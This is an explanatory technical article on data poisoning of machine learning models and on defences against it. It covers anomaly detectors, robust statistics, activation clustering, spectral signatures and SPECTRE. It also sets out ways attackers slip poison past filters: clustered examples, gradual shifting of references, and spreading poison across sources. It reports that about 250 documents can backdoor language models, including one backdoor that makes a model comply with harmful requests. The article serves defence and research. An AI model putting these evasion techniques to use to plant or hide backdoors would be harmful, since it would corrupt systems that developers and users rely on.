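The same argument applies to the share of values at or below x, so the KS distance can't exceed e either. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also at most e. MMD² with a Gaussian kernel is at most 2e², which is 0.0002 for 1% poison. PSI and chi-squared have no such limit because they divide by the reference share, so a value that was rare or absent in the reference data can make them very large.

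These limits describe how far poison shifts a batch from what it would otherwise have been. The developer compares the batch with earlier data, which also differs from it for ordinary reasons, so the poison's effect has to stand out from those differences.

A small overall shift may still be a large change within one group. Dahme relabelled 48 of about 182 truck recordings as cars, which moved the share of each label by less than one percentage point. A one-point threshold would miss this change. But the number of recordings labelled as trucks fell by about a quarter, and a developer with trustworthy earlier labels could have noticed the drop by measuring each change relative to the label's usual share.

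### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Experiments by Souly and colleagues contradict researchers' earlier assumption that attackers need to poison a fixed percentage of the data. If that assumption were true, the limit would matter less, and large models would be hard to poison because even a small percentage of their data is an enormous amount of text.

The researchers trained 72 language models in four sizes. For each size, they used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training data per parameter, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents.

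The trigger, an unusual string of characters, made a model write gibberish. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text, a score of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but 100 documents were too few. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

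A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The table shows what this means for a check that raises an alarm when any token's share changes by one percentage point:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Largest possible shift (e) | Factor below a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 290 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 950 |
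| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 3,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 6,200 |

The attack works equally well in every row, but it can shift the token distribution less as the dataset grows. An attacker would need at least 1.5 million documents of the same length to move any token's share by one percentage point in the largest dataset.

Lowering the threshold by a factor of 6,000 would not help. "The" makes up roughly 5% of English text, and a rise to 5.00016% would then raise an alarm. A few more sports reports or cooking recipes than last month would cause much larger shifts. A chi-squared test might well show a significant difference between the two datasets, as it did in Google's experiment, but it would also show one between any two large collections of web text.

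Checking smaller batches helps somewhat, because poisoned documents can make up a larger share of each one. If all 250 documents arrived together, they would make up 1% of a batch of 42 million tokens. A developer could also compare each website's new text with its earlier text, since a sudden takeover might change most of it. But an attacker can spread the documents over many batches and sites, and a new website has no earlier text to compare.

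Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. One made an existing model switch from English to German. Another, planted through poisoned data in fine-tuning (the shorter training that follows the main run), made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Tests of general ability didn't reveal the problem either. On eight standard benchmarks, the model that switched languages scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

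The experiments cover only models of up to 13 billion parameters and fairly simple behaviours, and more complicated behaviours may need more poisoned data. An appendix reports that the backdoors planted in the main training run did not survive later fine-tuning on clean data. Hu and colleagues have since found planted behaviour that did survive, so developers can't rely on later training to remove it.

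### Counting rare words

Even with the limit on the shift, 250 poisoned documents can leave a visible trace. Suppose the trigger is a string that appeared once in last year's data and now appears once in each poisoned document. Its share of 260 billion tokens is about one in a billion, far too small for the largest-change measure to detect. But its count has risen from 1 to about 250. In a chi-squared sum over two datasets of equal size, this string alone would contribute about 249²/1, or 62,000.

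A developer can therefore list the strings whose counts have grown most in proportion to their earlier counts and look at the documents that contain them. This is a defence against the triggers in these experiments, which were an odd string or a few invented Latin-sounding words.

The list will be long, though, because roughly half of the distinct words in a large collection of text occur only once, and every new crawl brings names, product codes and misspellings that no earlier crawl contained. A typing error in a website's page template may appear thousands of times overnight. Souly and colleagues make the same objection to searching for anomalous inputs in general, since real data contains so many harmless anomalies. The developer can use the count only to find candidates, and a person or a text filter still has to judge each one.

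Counting single words fails if the trigger consists of common words. A word that makes up one token in a thousand occurs 260 million times in the largest dataset, so 250 more occurrences raise its count by only 0.0001%. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a test with an everyday word as the trigger for a model that handles pictures and text. A filter measured the distance between clean and poisoned examples, but the distances overlapped too much for any threshold to separate the two groups. Other researchers have built triggers from sentence structure, writing style or punctuation, which need no rare word.

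A developer could count combinations of words instead, to catch a trigger that joins common words in an unusual way. But a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, so even an ordinary new document is likely to contain some that don't appear in the reference data.

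## Finding unusual individual examples

A few poisoned records hardly change the distribution of a batch, but each of them may still look odd beside the others. An anomaly detector gives every example an anomaly score, a number for how unusual it is compared with the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe how developers use such scores for data sanitization:

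1. Fit the detector, which means computing whatever the score needs, such as the average example of each class.
2. Score every example.
3. Remove a chosen share of each class, for example the 5% with the highest scores.
4. Train the model on the rest.

The developer has to guess what share of the examples to remove, because they don't know how many are bad. Suppose 10,000 emails arrive for training a spam filter and 30 are poisoned. Removing 5% discards 500 emails, at least 470 of them clean. A batch of the same size with no poisoned emails would also lose 500.

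### Six anomaly scores

Suppose the developer describes each email by the number of sales words it contains and its length in hundreds of words. Ordinary emails average 2 sales words and spam averages 12, while both average 300 words in length. The centres of the two classes are then the points (2, 3) and (12, 3).

The simplest score is the distance between an example x and the centre μ of the class it is labelled with:

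s(x) = ‖x − μ‖

An email labelled "ordinary" with 2 sales words and 1,100 words in total lies at (2, 11) and scores 8. Another with 10 sales words and 300 words in total lies at (10, 3) and also scores 8. The long email is probably harmless, since length doesn't distinguish the classes, but the other one may well be mislabelled spam. The slab score tells them apart by looking only along the line between the two centres:

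s(x) = |(μ_ordinary − μ_spam) · (x − μ)|

The long email now scores 0, and the email with many sales words scores 80. The slab score works if harmful examples are unusual in the direction that separates the classes, but it misses examples that are unusual only in other directions.

A developer can also train a model on all of the data and use its training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits each example. For the linear models that Koh and colleagues studied, this is the hinge loss:

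s(x) = max(0, 1 − y f(x))

Here y is +1 for ordinary email and −1 for spam, and f(x) is the model's output, which is positive if the model considers the email ordinary. If the output is −2 for an email labelled "ordinary", the loss is 3. If the output is +2, the loss is 0. The loss helps find poison only if the model fits the poison poorly, and a flexible model may fit it very well. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested this score on attacks that make an image classifier misidentify one chosen picture. Dropping the images with the highest loss removed many clean ones and left much of the harmful poison in place.

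Some examples are unusual only in how their features combine. Emails with more words usually have more sentences, so if the developer plots one against the other, most emails lie near a line. An email with 300 words in 2 sentences lies far from it, even though neither number is strange by itself. With more features, the line becomes a low-rank subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the data. The score is the part of the example that the subspace leaves out:

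s(x) = ‖x − VVᵀx‖

The columns of V are the main directions of the data. Koh and colleagues kept the fewest directions that together account for at least 95% of the data's total squared size. The method works only if the features are related and the poison breaks that relationship.

Distances to a centre make little sense if a class consists of several groups. Ordinary mail may include short family messages and long work reports, with almost nothing in between, where the centre lies. The k-nearest-neighbour score avoids centres:

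s(x) = distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour

With k = 5, an email scores low if at least five others are close to it, so six copies of the same poisoned email all score 0 and go undetected. An exact search is also slow for large datasets, since a million examples form about 500 billion pairs.

An isolation forest needs no distances at all. The software takes a small random sample, picks a random feature, splits the sample at a random value of that feature, and keeps splitting the parts until each example is alone. Unusual examples tend to end up alone after fewer splits. The software repeats this with many samples and computes

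s(x) = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate x and c is the number expected for a typical example. For samples of 256 examples, c is about 10.2. An email that is alone after 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5. Isolation forests are fast enough for large batches. However, each split uses only one feature, so they are less suited to odd combinations such as 300 words in 2 sentences.

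### How an outlier can hide itself

Developers often fit a detector on the same data that it has to check. An extreme value can then distort the standard that the detector compares it with, which statisticians call masking. Suppose ten emails contain the following numbers of links:

10, 11, 9, 10, 12, 10, 11, 9, 10, 100

The usual test is the z-score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, with an alarm above 3. The last email has raised the mean to 19.2 and the standard deviation to 28.4, so its z-score is

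z = (100 − 19.2) / 28.4 ≈ 2.8

and it passes. An email with a million links would pass as well. In a set of n values, no z-score can exceed (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten values.

Robust statistics are summaries that a minority of extreme values can't move far. The median of the ten values is 10. The distances from it are 0 four times, 1 four times, 2 once and 90 once, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. The robust version of the z-score is

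z_robust = 0.6745 × (100 − 10) / 1 ≈ 61

The factor 0.6745 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data follows a bell curve. The email with 12 links scores 1.3, so a threshold of 3 now flags only the right email.

Fitting on trusted data works too. If the developer had already checked the first nine emails, their mean of 10.2 and standard deviation of 0.97 would give the last email a z-score of about 92.

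Masking gets worse as outliers become more numerous. If a share e of the values sits together far from the rest, their z-scores can't rise above about √((1 − e)/e), however far away they are. The limit is about 10 when 1% of the values are bad, 3 at 10%, and 2 at 20%. The median and MAD stay reliable until nearly half of the values are bad. But if more than half of the values are identical, the MAD is zero and calculating the robust score means dividing by zero. This is common in text, because most words are absent from most documents.

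### Masking with hundreds of features

When examples have many features, an attacker can make one feature extreme and still pass even a correctly fitted distance check. Suppose each example has 784 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean example is then √784 = 28 from the centre. An example that is exactly average in 783 features and 28 standard deviations from the mean in the last one is the same distance away.

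Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much more damage an attacker can do when the detector is fitted on poisoned data. They trained a linear model to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s in 784-pixel images, and removed examples that were too far from their class centre or too far out on the slab score. They first gave the detector the true centres, computed from clean data alone. The model's error rate stayed at or below 4% in all their attacks, even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data.

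They then computed the centres from the clean and poisoned data together, as a developer without trusted data would have to. The same amount of poison now raised the error rate from 1% to 40%. On photos of dogs and fish, the error rate rose from 1% to 22%. The poison had moved the class centres, which turned the line between them, so the detector accepted poison far outside the original limits. With 5% poison or less, both image datasets remained safe.

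If possible, a developer should therefore fit the detector on examples that people have checked. These examples have to be recent and varied, or the detector will remove good examples of anything new. Without such a set, the developer can use robust statistics instead, but taking the median of each feature separately ignores how the features relate, and methods that account for these relationships need much more data.

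### A limit on the damage

An experiment can show only how a defence performs against the attacks it includes. Steinhardt and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the damage from any attack, including those not yet invented.

Their argument starts with an arbitrary model θ. Let L(θ) be its average loss on the clean data, M(θ) the largest loss it can have on any example that the detector accepts, and ε the amount of poison as a share of the clean data. Whichever examples the attacker chooses, the total loss of θ on clean and poisoned data together is at most

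U(θ) = L(θ) + ε M(θ)

Training selects the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss is at most U(θ). Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean data alone is also at most U(θ). This bound holds for every θ, so the researchers search for the θ that makes it lowest. If some model has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and at most 0.2 on any accepted example, then 30% poison can't raise the trained model's loss on clean data above 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08.

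With the true centres and 30% poison, the certified limits on the error rate were 7% for the handwritten digits and 10% for the dogs and fish. Film reviews were far easier to attack. Even when the detector had the true centres, adding only 3% poison raised the error rate of a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the writer liked the film, so harmful poison could easily stay within the distance limits.

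The guarantee holds only if the model performs about as well on new data as on its training data, removing outliers doesn't change the clean data much, and the loss is convex. Convex means roughly that training can't get stuck in a poor solution, which rules out neural networks. The calculation requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer it as a way to compare defences at the design stage, not as a check on incoming data. The guarantee also limits only the average loss, so a model with a backdoor that doesn't affect ordinary inputs can stay under even a very low limit.

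*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) develops an approach that does work with neural networks. In the basic version, the developer splits the training data among many models, which then vote on each answer. A poisoned example affects only the model that trained on it, so it can change only one vote. If 50 models vote 38 to 12, 12 or fewer poisoned examples cannot overturn the answer. Protection against 250 would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models. Each would train on less than 0.2% of the data, which is too little for most models to learn much.

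### Testing what an example does

A developer can also measure whether training on an example makes a model worse, regardless of how the example looks. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who poisoned a spam filter in 2008, proposed this defence, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

To test an email, RONI draws 20 emails for training and 50 for validation from the existing pool. It trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new email, then compares their mistakes on the 50. It repeats this five times with different draws and rejects the email if it causes too many extra mistakes on average. The training set must be small because one email among 21 can noticeably change the filter, but the effect of one among 10,000 would usually be too small to measure.

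Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of their attack email, which was spam padded with common words. Each attack email caused the filter to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, out of roughly 25 in the validation set. No ordinary spam message caused it to misjudge more than 4.4 more. A threshold between these two values flagged every attack email and no ordinary spam, though the researchers called the experiment preliminary.

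RONI could not detect the emails in a targeted attack meant to block a competitor's bid. Training on those emails barely reduces accuracy on the validation emails, because no validation email resembles the bid. RONI also misses backdoors because the developer has no validation examples that contain the trigger, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. It would probably miss poisoned examples that do harm only in large numbers too, since it tests one example at a time.

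The test also requires too much computation for a large neural network. Checking 10,000 emails takes at least 50,000 short training runs, which is manageable for a filter that counts words.

### Clustering a network's activations

Chen and colleagues looked for backdoors inside the trained network instead. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The activations of the last layer before the answer represent the features the network uses to decide. In the traffic-sign backdoor, the network gives the same answer for a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the sticker, but it relies on different features for each, so their activations differ.

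Activation clustering trains a network on the suspect data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example. For each class, it compresses the activations to about ten numbers per example and divides the examples into two clusters. On handwritten digits with 10% poison, this separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the method's success depended largely on using the trained network's activations.

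The clustering software always produces two clusters, even for a clean class, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Their relative sizes give a first indication, since clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15. But a class of traffic signs with 30% poison split 71/29, much like a clean one. A more reliable test requires training a new network without the suspicious cluster and using it to classify the examples in that cluster. The new network gave the original label to at most 5% of the examples in poisoned clusters, compared with 57% to 100% in clean ones.

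A person can also inspect the clusters. In a set of film reviews, the smaller cluster of supposedly negative reviews had "good" and "fun" among its main words, along with an odd signature that was the trigger.

In these tests, poisoned examples made up a large share of a class, between 10% and 33%. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the clusters no longer separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel.

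### Spectral signatures step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use a trained network's activations, but they give each example a score instead of forming clusters. The developer supplies an upper estimate, E, of the number of poisoned examples, and then:

1. trains a network on the suspect data;
2. takes all examples with the same label and records each one's activations in a late layer, R(x);
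3. subtracts the class average, R̄, from each;
4. finds the direction v in which the results vary most;
5. computes each example's score, s(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²;
6. removes the 1.5 × E examples with the highest scores, and repeats steps 2 to 6 for every other label;
7. trains a new network from scratch on what remains.

The method works because a distant group of poisoned examples adds variance along the line between it and the clean examples. If a share ε of a class is poisoned and the averages of the two groups are a distance d apart, the added variance is ε(1 − ε)d². Suppose the clean activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 5% of the class is poisoned and lies 10 units away. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75, so the variance in its direction is about 5.75, compared with about 1 in the others, and v points towards the poison. The class average moves by only 0.5,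 so poisoned examples score about 9.5² ≈ 90, while clean ones average a little over 1.

Tran and colleagues proved that the separation succeeds if d² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group. Rarer poison therefore has to stand out more to meet this condition. The groups must be about 11 standard deviations apart for 5% poison and 24 for 1%. The method can also work at smaller distances, since the researchers didn't try to find the best constant.

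They tested the method in 2018 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark that served as the trigger. In most runs, the method removed all or nearly all of these images, and the trigger then worked on the retrained network about as rarely as on one trained without poisoned images. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 74% to 2%. The same scores computed from the raw pixels didn't reveal the poisoned images.

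With E = 250, the method removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean. Accuracy on ordinary photos stayed between 92% and 93%, so losing them did little harm here. It might matter more if they included the only examples of something rare.

Later tests were less favourable. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied spectral signatures to sets of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned without a visible trigger. The method flagged 135 images in each set, but for most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned. Researchers have nevertheless kept adapting the method. For instance, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process program code.

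### SPECTRE and robust statistics

The spectral signatures method scores examples along the direction in which their activations vary most, so it fails when clean examples vary more in some other direction than the whole dataset does in the direction that separates out the poison. Suppose the clean activations have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and lie 3 units from the clean mean in the second direction. The poison raises the variance in the second direction from 0.25 to about 0.68, still far below the 9 in the first. The method then scores examples along the first direction, where the poisoned ones look normal.

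*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by rescaling the activations so that the clean examples vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening. In the example, the poison is then 6 standard deviations from the clean mean. It raises the variance in its direction from 1 to about 2.7, while the variance in the other direction stays at 1.

To rescale correctly, the developer needs the mean and covariance of the clean examples (the covariance describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together). Poisoned examples are mixed in with the clean ones, so ordinary estimates suffer from masking. SPECTRE instead uses robust estimates, which are the many-dimensional counterparts of the median and MAD. After rescaling, it scores each example by its distance from the mean, giving more weight to directions in which the data still varies too much.

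Hayase and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a single changed pixel as the trigger. The table shows how often the trigger worked after each method had removed the suspicious images and the network had trained again:

| Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
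| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures and clustering both made the backdoor stronger, because they removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. The clustering was a simplified version of Chen and colleagues' method that removed random members of one cluster, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the original method.

The researchers also left out parts of SPECTRE to see which mattered. With 125 poisoned images, it found none without rescaling, 51 when it rescaled with the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust one. The poisoned images had distorted the ordinary estimate enough to hide many of them, much like the email with 100 links.

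The number of examples needed for robust estimation grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had only 5,000 images per class and 4,096 activations per image, so they reduced the activations to a few dozen dimensions before estimating anything. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the clean activations follow a bell curve. Perhaps for such reasons, SPECTRE's performance varies. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on a different kind of attack and found that it separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10.

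### Running the checks in quarantine

Once fitted, detectors based on class distances or isolation forests can score new examples as they arrive, so they suit screening data at ingestion. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE need a network trained on the suspect data. The developer has to quarantine that data, train a network just to find the suspicious examples, remove them and then train the real network. This at least doubles the training compute, which may be acceptable for a small image classifier but hardly for a large language model.

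Using last month's trusted network instead would avoid the extra training but probably lose most of the signal. Poisoned examples stand out in the activations because the network has learned to rely on the trigger, which a network trained without the trigger would not have learned to do.

Small batches cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a backdoor in their traffic-sign network when they poisoned 10% or less of the target class. If an attacker spreads poison over many days, a network trained on one day's data may not learn the trigger, in which case the check will find nothing. It is safer to run these methods on all the accumulated data before a major training run than on each batch separately.

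Yang and colleagues' method, EPIC, needs no separate network because it removes poisoned examples while the real network trains. It compares the examples' gradients, the directions in which they push the network's parameters. The poisoned images that made an attack succeed soon developed gradients unlike any others, so EPIC repeatedly drops such isolated examples. In one test, only 8% of 500 poisoned images were responsible for the attack's success, so EPIC didn't have to find them all. EPIC reduced accuracy only slightly, but it relies on harmful examples being isolated. Koh and colleagues showed that attackers can get past several of the simpler detectors by placing poisoned examples close together.

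Most of these methods also group the examples by label before comparing them. Web text used to train a language model has no such labels, so good results on photographs don't show that the methods would work on web text.

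## Poisoned examples made to look normal

Anomaly detection relies on harmful examples looking unusual. An attacker who knows which detector a developer uses can search for examples that do harm and still get a low anomaly score. Koh and colleagues measured how well this works in a 2018 study, which *Machine Learning* published in 2022.

### Five detectors against 3% poison

The researchers attacked linear classifiers, which give every feature a weight and add up the results. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data, or 124 emails for the Enron collection of spam and ordinary mail, which has 4,137 training emails. Before training, the defender scored the examples with one of five detectors and removed the highest-scoring 5% of each class. The detectors used the scores described in the previous section, except for the isolation forest. The researchers tested each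 attack against every detector separately and judged it by its worst result.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

Even 1% poison, or about 41 emails, raised the error rate on Enron to 13%. The attacks also needed little computing power. One reached a 17% error rate after 27 seconds on two processor cores.

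Older attacks did much worse against the same detectors. One that only changes labels raised the error rate on Enron by two percentage points, even though it only had to evade the detector that measures distance from the class centre. Two others reached an error rate of at most about 10%, even after the researchers had partly adapted them to the test. A developer who had tested the detectors only against these attacks would have thought the detectors fairly safe.

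### Why the detectors accepted the poison

Three of the detectors failed because the poisoned examples were close together, which is enough to give them low nearest-neighbour scores. A tight group can also shift the low-rank subspace towards itself. A model that learns to fit one example in the group fits the others too, so their training loss is low. Koh and colleagues found that removing the nearest-neighbour and subspace detectors would not have made their attacks any more effective.

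The other two detectors, based on distance from the class centre and on the slab score, are harder to distort, since 3% poison barely moves the average of a class. But because their limits barely move, the attacker can work out which region is safe and choose the most damaging examples within it.

Examples inside the limits can do a lot of damage if they all push the same way. Suppose each email has d independent features with a standard deviation of 1 that follow a bell curve. A typical email is then about √d from the centre. If a share e of the emails is poisoned, and all the poisoned ones are at that typical distance in the same direction, they move the average by

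e × √d

With 3% poison and one feature, this is 0.03 standard deviations. With 5,116 features, one for each word counted in the Enron emails, it is about 2. Each poisoned email could plausibly have come from the clean distribution, and only the group as a whole is unusual. Real word counts are neither independent nor bell-shaped, but the example shows why Koh and colleagues doubt that better models of ordinary data would solve the problem.

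### Two distinct examples can be enough

Koh and colleagues proved that placing the poison close together doesn't make it less effective against two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, so a developer using them gains no protection when an attacker does this.

Their theorem covers a defender who sorts examples into two classes and discards everything outside a fixed region before training. The region must be convex for each class, so any point on a straight line between two accepted points is also accepted. If some set of n poisoned examples inside the region makes the defender learn a particular model, then a set of at most n examples with only two distinct members, one in each class, produces exactly the same model.

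The proof uses the fact that training such a model ends when the pushes from all the examples balance:

λθ + Σ(clean) ∇ℓ + Σ(poisoned) ∇ℓ = 0

Here θ is the model's list of weights, ∇ℓ is the gradient of one example's loss, and λθ comes from regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The poisoned examples affect the equation only through the sum of their gradients, so any other set with the same sum leads to the same model. For these classifiers, copies of a single accepted example can replace all the poison in one class. An attack on a support vector machine with k classes needs at most k(k − 1) distinct poisoned examples, or 90 for the ten handwritten digits.

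The theorem allows fractional numbers of copies. It also assumes that the accepted region stays fixed, whereas real detectors recompute their limits from data that includes the poison. The researchers expect this to help the attacker, because the limits tend to move towards a concentrated group.

Koh and colleagues argue that an attacker could evade a filter for exact duplicates by adding small random differences to the copies, which would make them distinct but keep them close together. A developer could delete near-duplicates too, but this would also remove legitimate mail such as newsletters and receipts. None of the five detectors checked for near-duplicates, so the experiments don't show how much such a filter would help.

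### What the attacker knew

The attacker in these experiments had the clean training data, the test data and a description of the defender's training method. Few real attackers know that much, but Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should work even against one who does. They also point out that an attacker who wants to cause particular mistakes, such as getting one website's false stories classified as real news, chooses the relevant test cases and so knows them in advance.

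In further tests, the attacker had some wrong information about how the defender trained the model. When the defender used a tenth of the regularisation the attacker expected, one attack still raised the Enron error rate to 22% against the centre-distance detector, while another left it below 10%. When the defender used a different loss function or went through the data only once, the loss detector greatly reduced the damage, but the other four detectors still failed. Keeping the training method secret therefore gives some protection, mainly to detectors that depend on the model.

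The test also favoured the attacker because nobody inspected the poisoned emails. Each was a list of word counts that didn't have to match any grammatical text, and its label could be obviously wrong. A reader would probably have noticed many of them, though a developer with millions of examples can't have people read them all.

Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on neural networks. The results might not carry over because training a linear classifier always leads to the same best solution, whereas a neural network can end up with different solutions depending on its random starting values.

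### Altered photos that a filter can't find

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that makes a neural network misidentify only one chosen picture, for example an otter as a dog. The poisoned training photos keep their correct labels, and in most of the tests no colour value changed by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, so people hardly notice the changes.

The researchers poisoned 500 of the 50,000 small photos in CIFAR-10, or 1%. Networks newly trained on the poisoned set gave the intended wrong answer in about 90% of trials, while accuracy on other photos fell by about 0.1 percentage points. The attack was weaker when the researchers knew less about the network. They uploaded a poisoned set of nearly a million photos to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing how. The intended wrong answer was among the model's top five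 guesses in all five runs, but came first in only one.

To test an outlier filter, the researchers poisoned 2,000 CIFAR-10 photos, all in one class of 5,000. When the filter removed 500 photos from that class, 248 were poisoned, compared with an average of 200 if the photos had been chosen at random. When it removed 1,000, 467 were poisoned, compared with 400 expected by chance. The filter performed poorly because the network's activations for poisoned photos were spread around the class centre in much the same way as those for clean photos.

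After the first filtering, 1,752 poisoned photos remained, more than three times as many as the attack had needed in the earlier test. This count doesn't prove the attack would still work, because Yang and colleagues found that only a small share of the photos poisoned by this method do the harm. But a filter that does little better than chance is unlikely to remove exactly those photos.

### Shifting the idea of normal

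Real data changes over time, so many detectors keep updating their reference from recently accepted batches. An attacker can exploit this through gradual poisoning, in which each poisoned batch shifts the reference slightly so that the next one also passes.

Suppose ordinary emails contain 2 sales words on average, and a developer accepts an email labelled "ordinary" if it has at most 5 more than the average. The attacker wants to get emails with 10 sales words accepted, but the limit is 7. After each batch, the developer recomputes the average from the accepted emails. If a share e of these comes from the attacker, who always stays exactly at the limit, the average c changes to

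c_new = (1 − e) × 2 + e × (c + 5)

| Limit on sales words | Attacker supplies 10% | Attacker supplies 40% | Attacker supplies everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| After 1 batch | 7.5 | 9 | 12 |
| After 2 batches | 7.55 | 9.8 | 17 |
| After 3 batches | 7.56 | 10.1 | 22 |

An attacker with 10% of the mail never gets near 10 words, because the clean emails in every batch pull the average back. With 40%, the attacker reaches 10 words in three batches. The last column describes any detector that keeps a separate reference for each source, such as a website's own earlier text. A site owner who changes the text slowly supplies both the new text and the reference it is checked against.

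Gradual poisoning also defeats checks that look for sudden changes, including the NSA's rule of thumb about abrupt and slow changes. Koh and colleagues describe an older method that uses each example's arrival time and assumes that an attack occupies only short stretches of a long training period. An attacker who spreads the poison over the whole period violates that assumption.

### Frozen references and limits on each source

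The simplest remedy is a frozen reference, a set of examples that people have checked and that the software never updates by itself. In the example above, the limit would stay at 7 however many batches arrived. However, legitimate changes build up too, so false alarms become more common. A developer can compare each batch with recent ones to catch sudden faults and with the frozen set to catch slow shifts. The developer can then replace the frozen set only after a person has reviewed the change.

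A frozen reference also helps against clustered poison. If a nearest-neighbour detector measures distances only to trusted examples, poisoned emails no longer get low scores by being close to each other. But a frozen reference does little against poison that stays within the limits around a class centre. Koh and colleagues found that their attack on Enron was only slightly weaker when the attacker worked out the limits from the clean data alone, so a detector fitted on clean data would have accepted much of the same poison. Steinhardt and colleagues similarly found that even the true class centres gave little protection for film reviews.

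Trusted data is also expensive, and a developer with a great deal of it could train on it alone. Koh and colleagues call it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop an attacker without causing the detector to reject clean examples unlike those in the set. Poisoned examples with correct-looking labels might even get into the trusted set, because the people who check it would see nothing wrong. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, still lists access to trusted validation data among the main factors in how well such defences work. Researchers continue to look for ways to clean data using verified examples, as in *SAGE* (2026).

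A developer can also limit how much of the data any one source supplies. In the gradual attack, this could keep the attacker's share at 10%, where the attack failed, instead of 40%, where it succeeded. The limit works only if new identities are hard to obtain, but Koh and colleagues note that adding data to a system can be as easy as creating a user account. If no sender could supply more than 0.5% of the Enron emails, an attacker would need about six accounts to add the 124 poisoned ones.

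Limiting the percentage of training data that can come from each website does not stop backdoors that need only a few hundred documents. In Souly and colleagues' largest experiment, a limit of 0.001% per website would have allowed 2.6 million tokens from each site, six times the total in all 250 poisoned documents. A limit of ten documents per site would have forced the attacker to use 25 sites, but it would also have excluded nearly all of Wikipedia.

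### A backdoor or a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that better detectors can't solve the problem in general, because nothing in the data itself distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature.

In one experiment, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result tended to label photos of other things "cat" if they contained a hat. Yet every poisoned photo was correctly labelled, and a collection that nobody had tampered with could also contain photos of cats in hats.

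Some backdoors arise without an attacker. In the original ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model answer "tennis ball". Other researchers found that adding antlers to photos in CIFAR-10 makes models more likely to answer "deer". It is hard to say why a detector should flag the hats but not the antlers. The difference is who added the photos and why, which can't be determined from the photos themselves.

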